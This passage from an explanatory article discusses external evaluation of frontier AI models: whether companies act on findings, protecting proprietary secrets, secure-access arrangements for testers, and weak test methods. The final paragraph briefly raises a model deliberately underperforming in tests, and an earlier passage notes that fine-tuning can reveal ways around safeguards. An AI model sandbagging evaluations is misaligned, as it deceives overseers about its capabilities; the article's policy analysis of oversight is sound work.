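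Evaluators also can't force a company to respond. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every flaw they found in the safeguards it was using, but the two organisations hadn't verified this. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* analyses public evidence of how companies have responded to evaluations. Public evidence can miss changes a company makes quietly, and it can't easily show whether the company would have made a change anyway.

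### Secrets and skills

Developers have real secrets to protect. Reuters reported in October, as The Straits Times notes, that companies feared evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. The fear is reasonable because the most useful evaluators work with several developers and can't forget what they learned at the last one. Apollo Research, which plans to inspect training, writes that this requires access to "some of the most sensitive IP in the world", though it still thinks outsiders should start doing it gradually. A helpful-only model is also dangerous in the wrong hands, and fine-tuning can reveal ways around a model's safeguards.

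*Expanding External Access* argues that developers can manage most of these risks as other industries do, with accounts that expire, records of who opened which file, confidentiality agreements and on-site reading rooms. Testers can even have some kinds of internal access through an interface, so the weights never leave the developer's servers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, examine technical safeguards for remote evaluations that would protect both evaluators and the developer's data. These measures take staff time, which is scarcest just before a launch.

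A shortage of good methods may be harder to fix. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure a test result means much outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI testing at Stanford University, added that results vary more as tests move from a single model to whole systems and groups of agents. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure that the promised access produces useful results. An evaluator with access to all the company's files would still have to decide whether five teams planning a crop defence can show what a weapons programme could do with the same model.

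Evaluators need fewer of a company's secrets to check a below-threshold finding than to check how the company trains its models. They could investigate most doubts about elicitation with a helpful-only model on the developer's own servers, enough computing time and the logs of the original test. They wouldn't need the weights, the training data or the training code unless they suspected that the model was deliberately underperforming.
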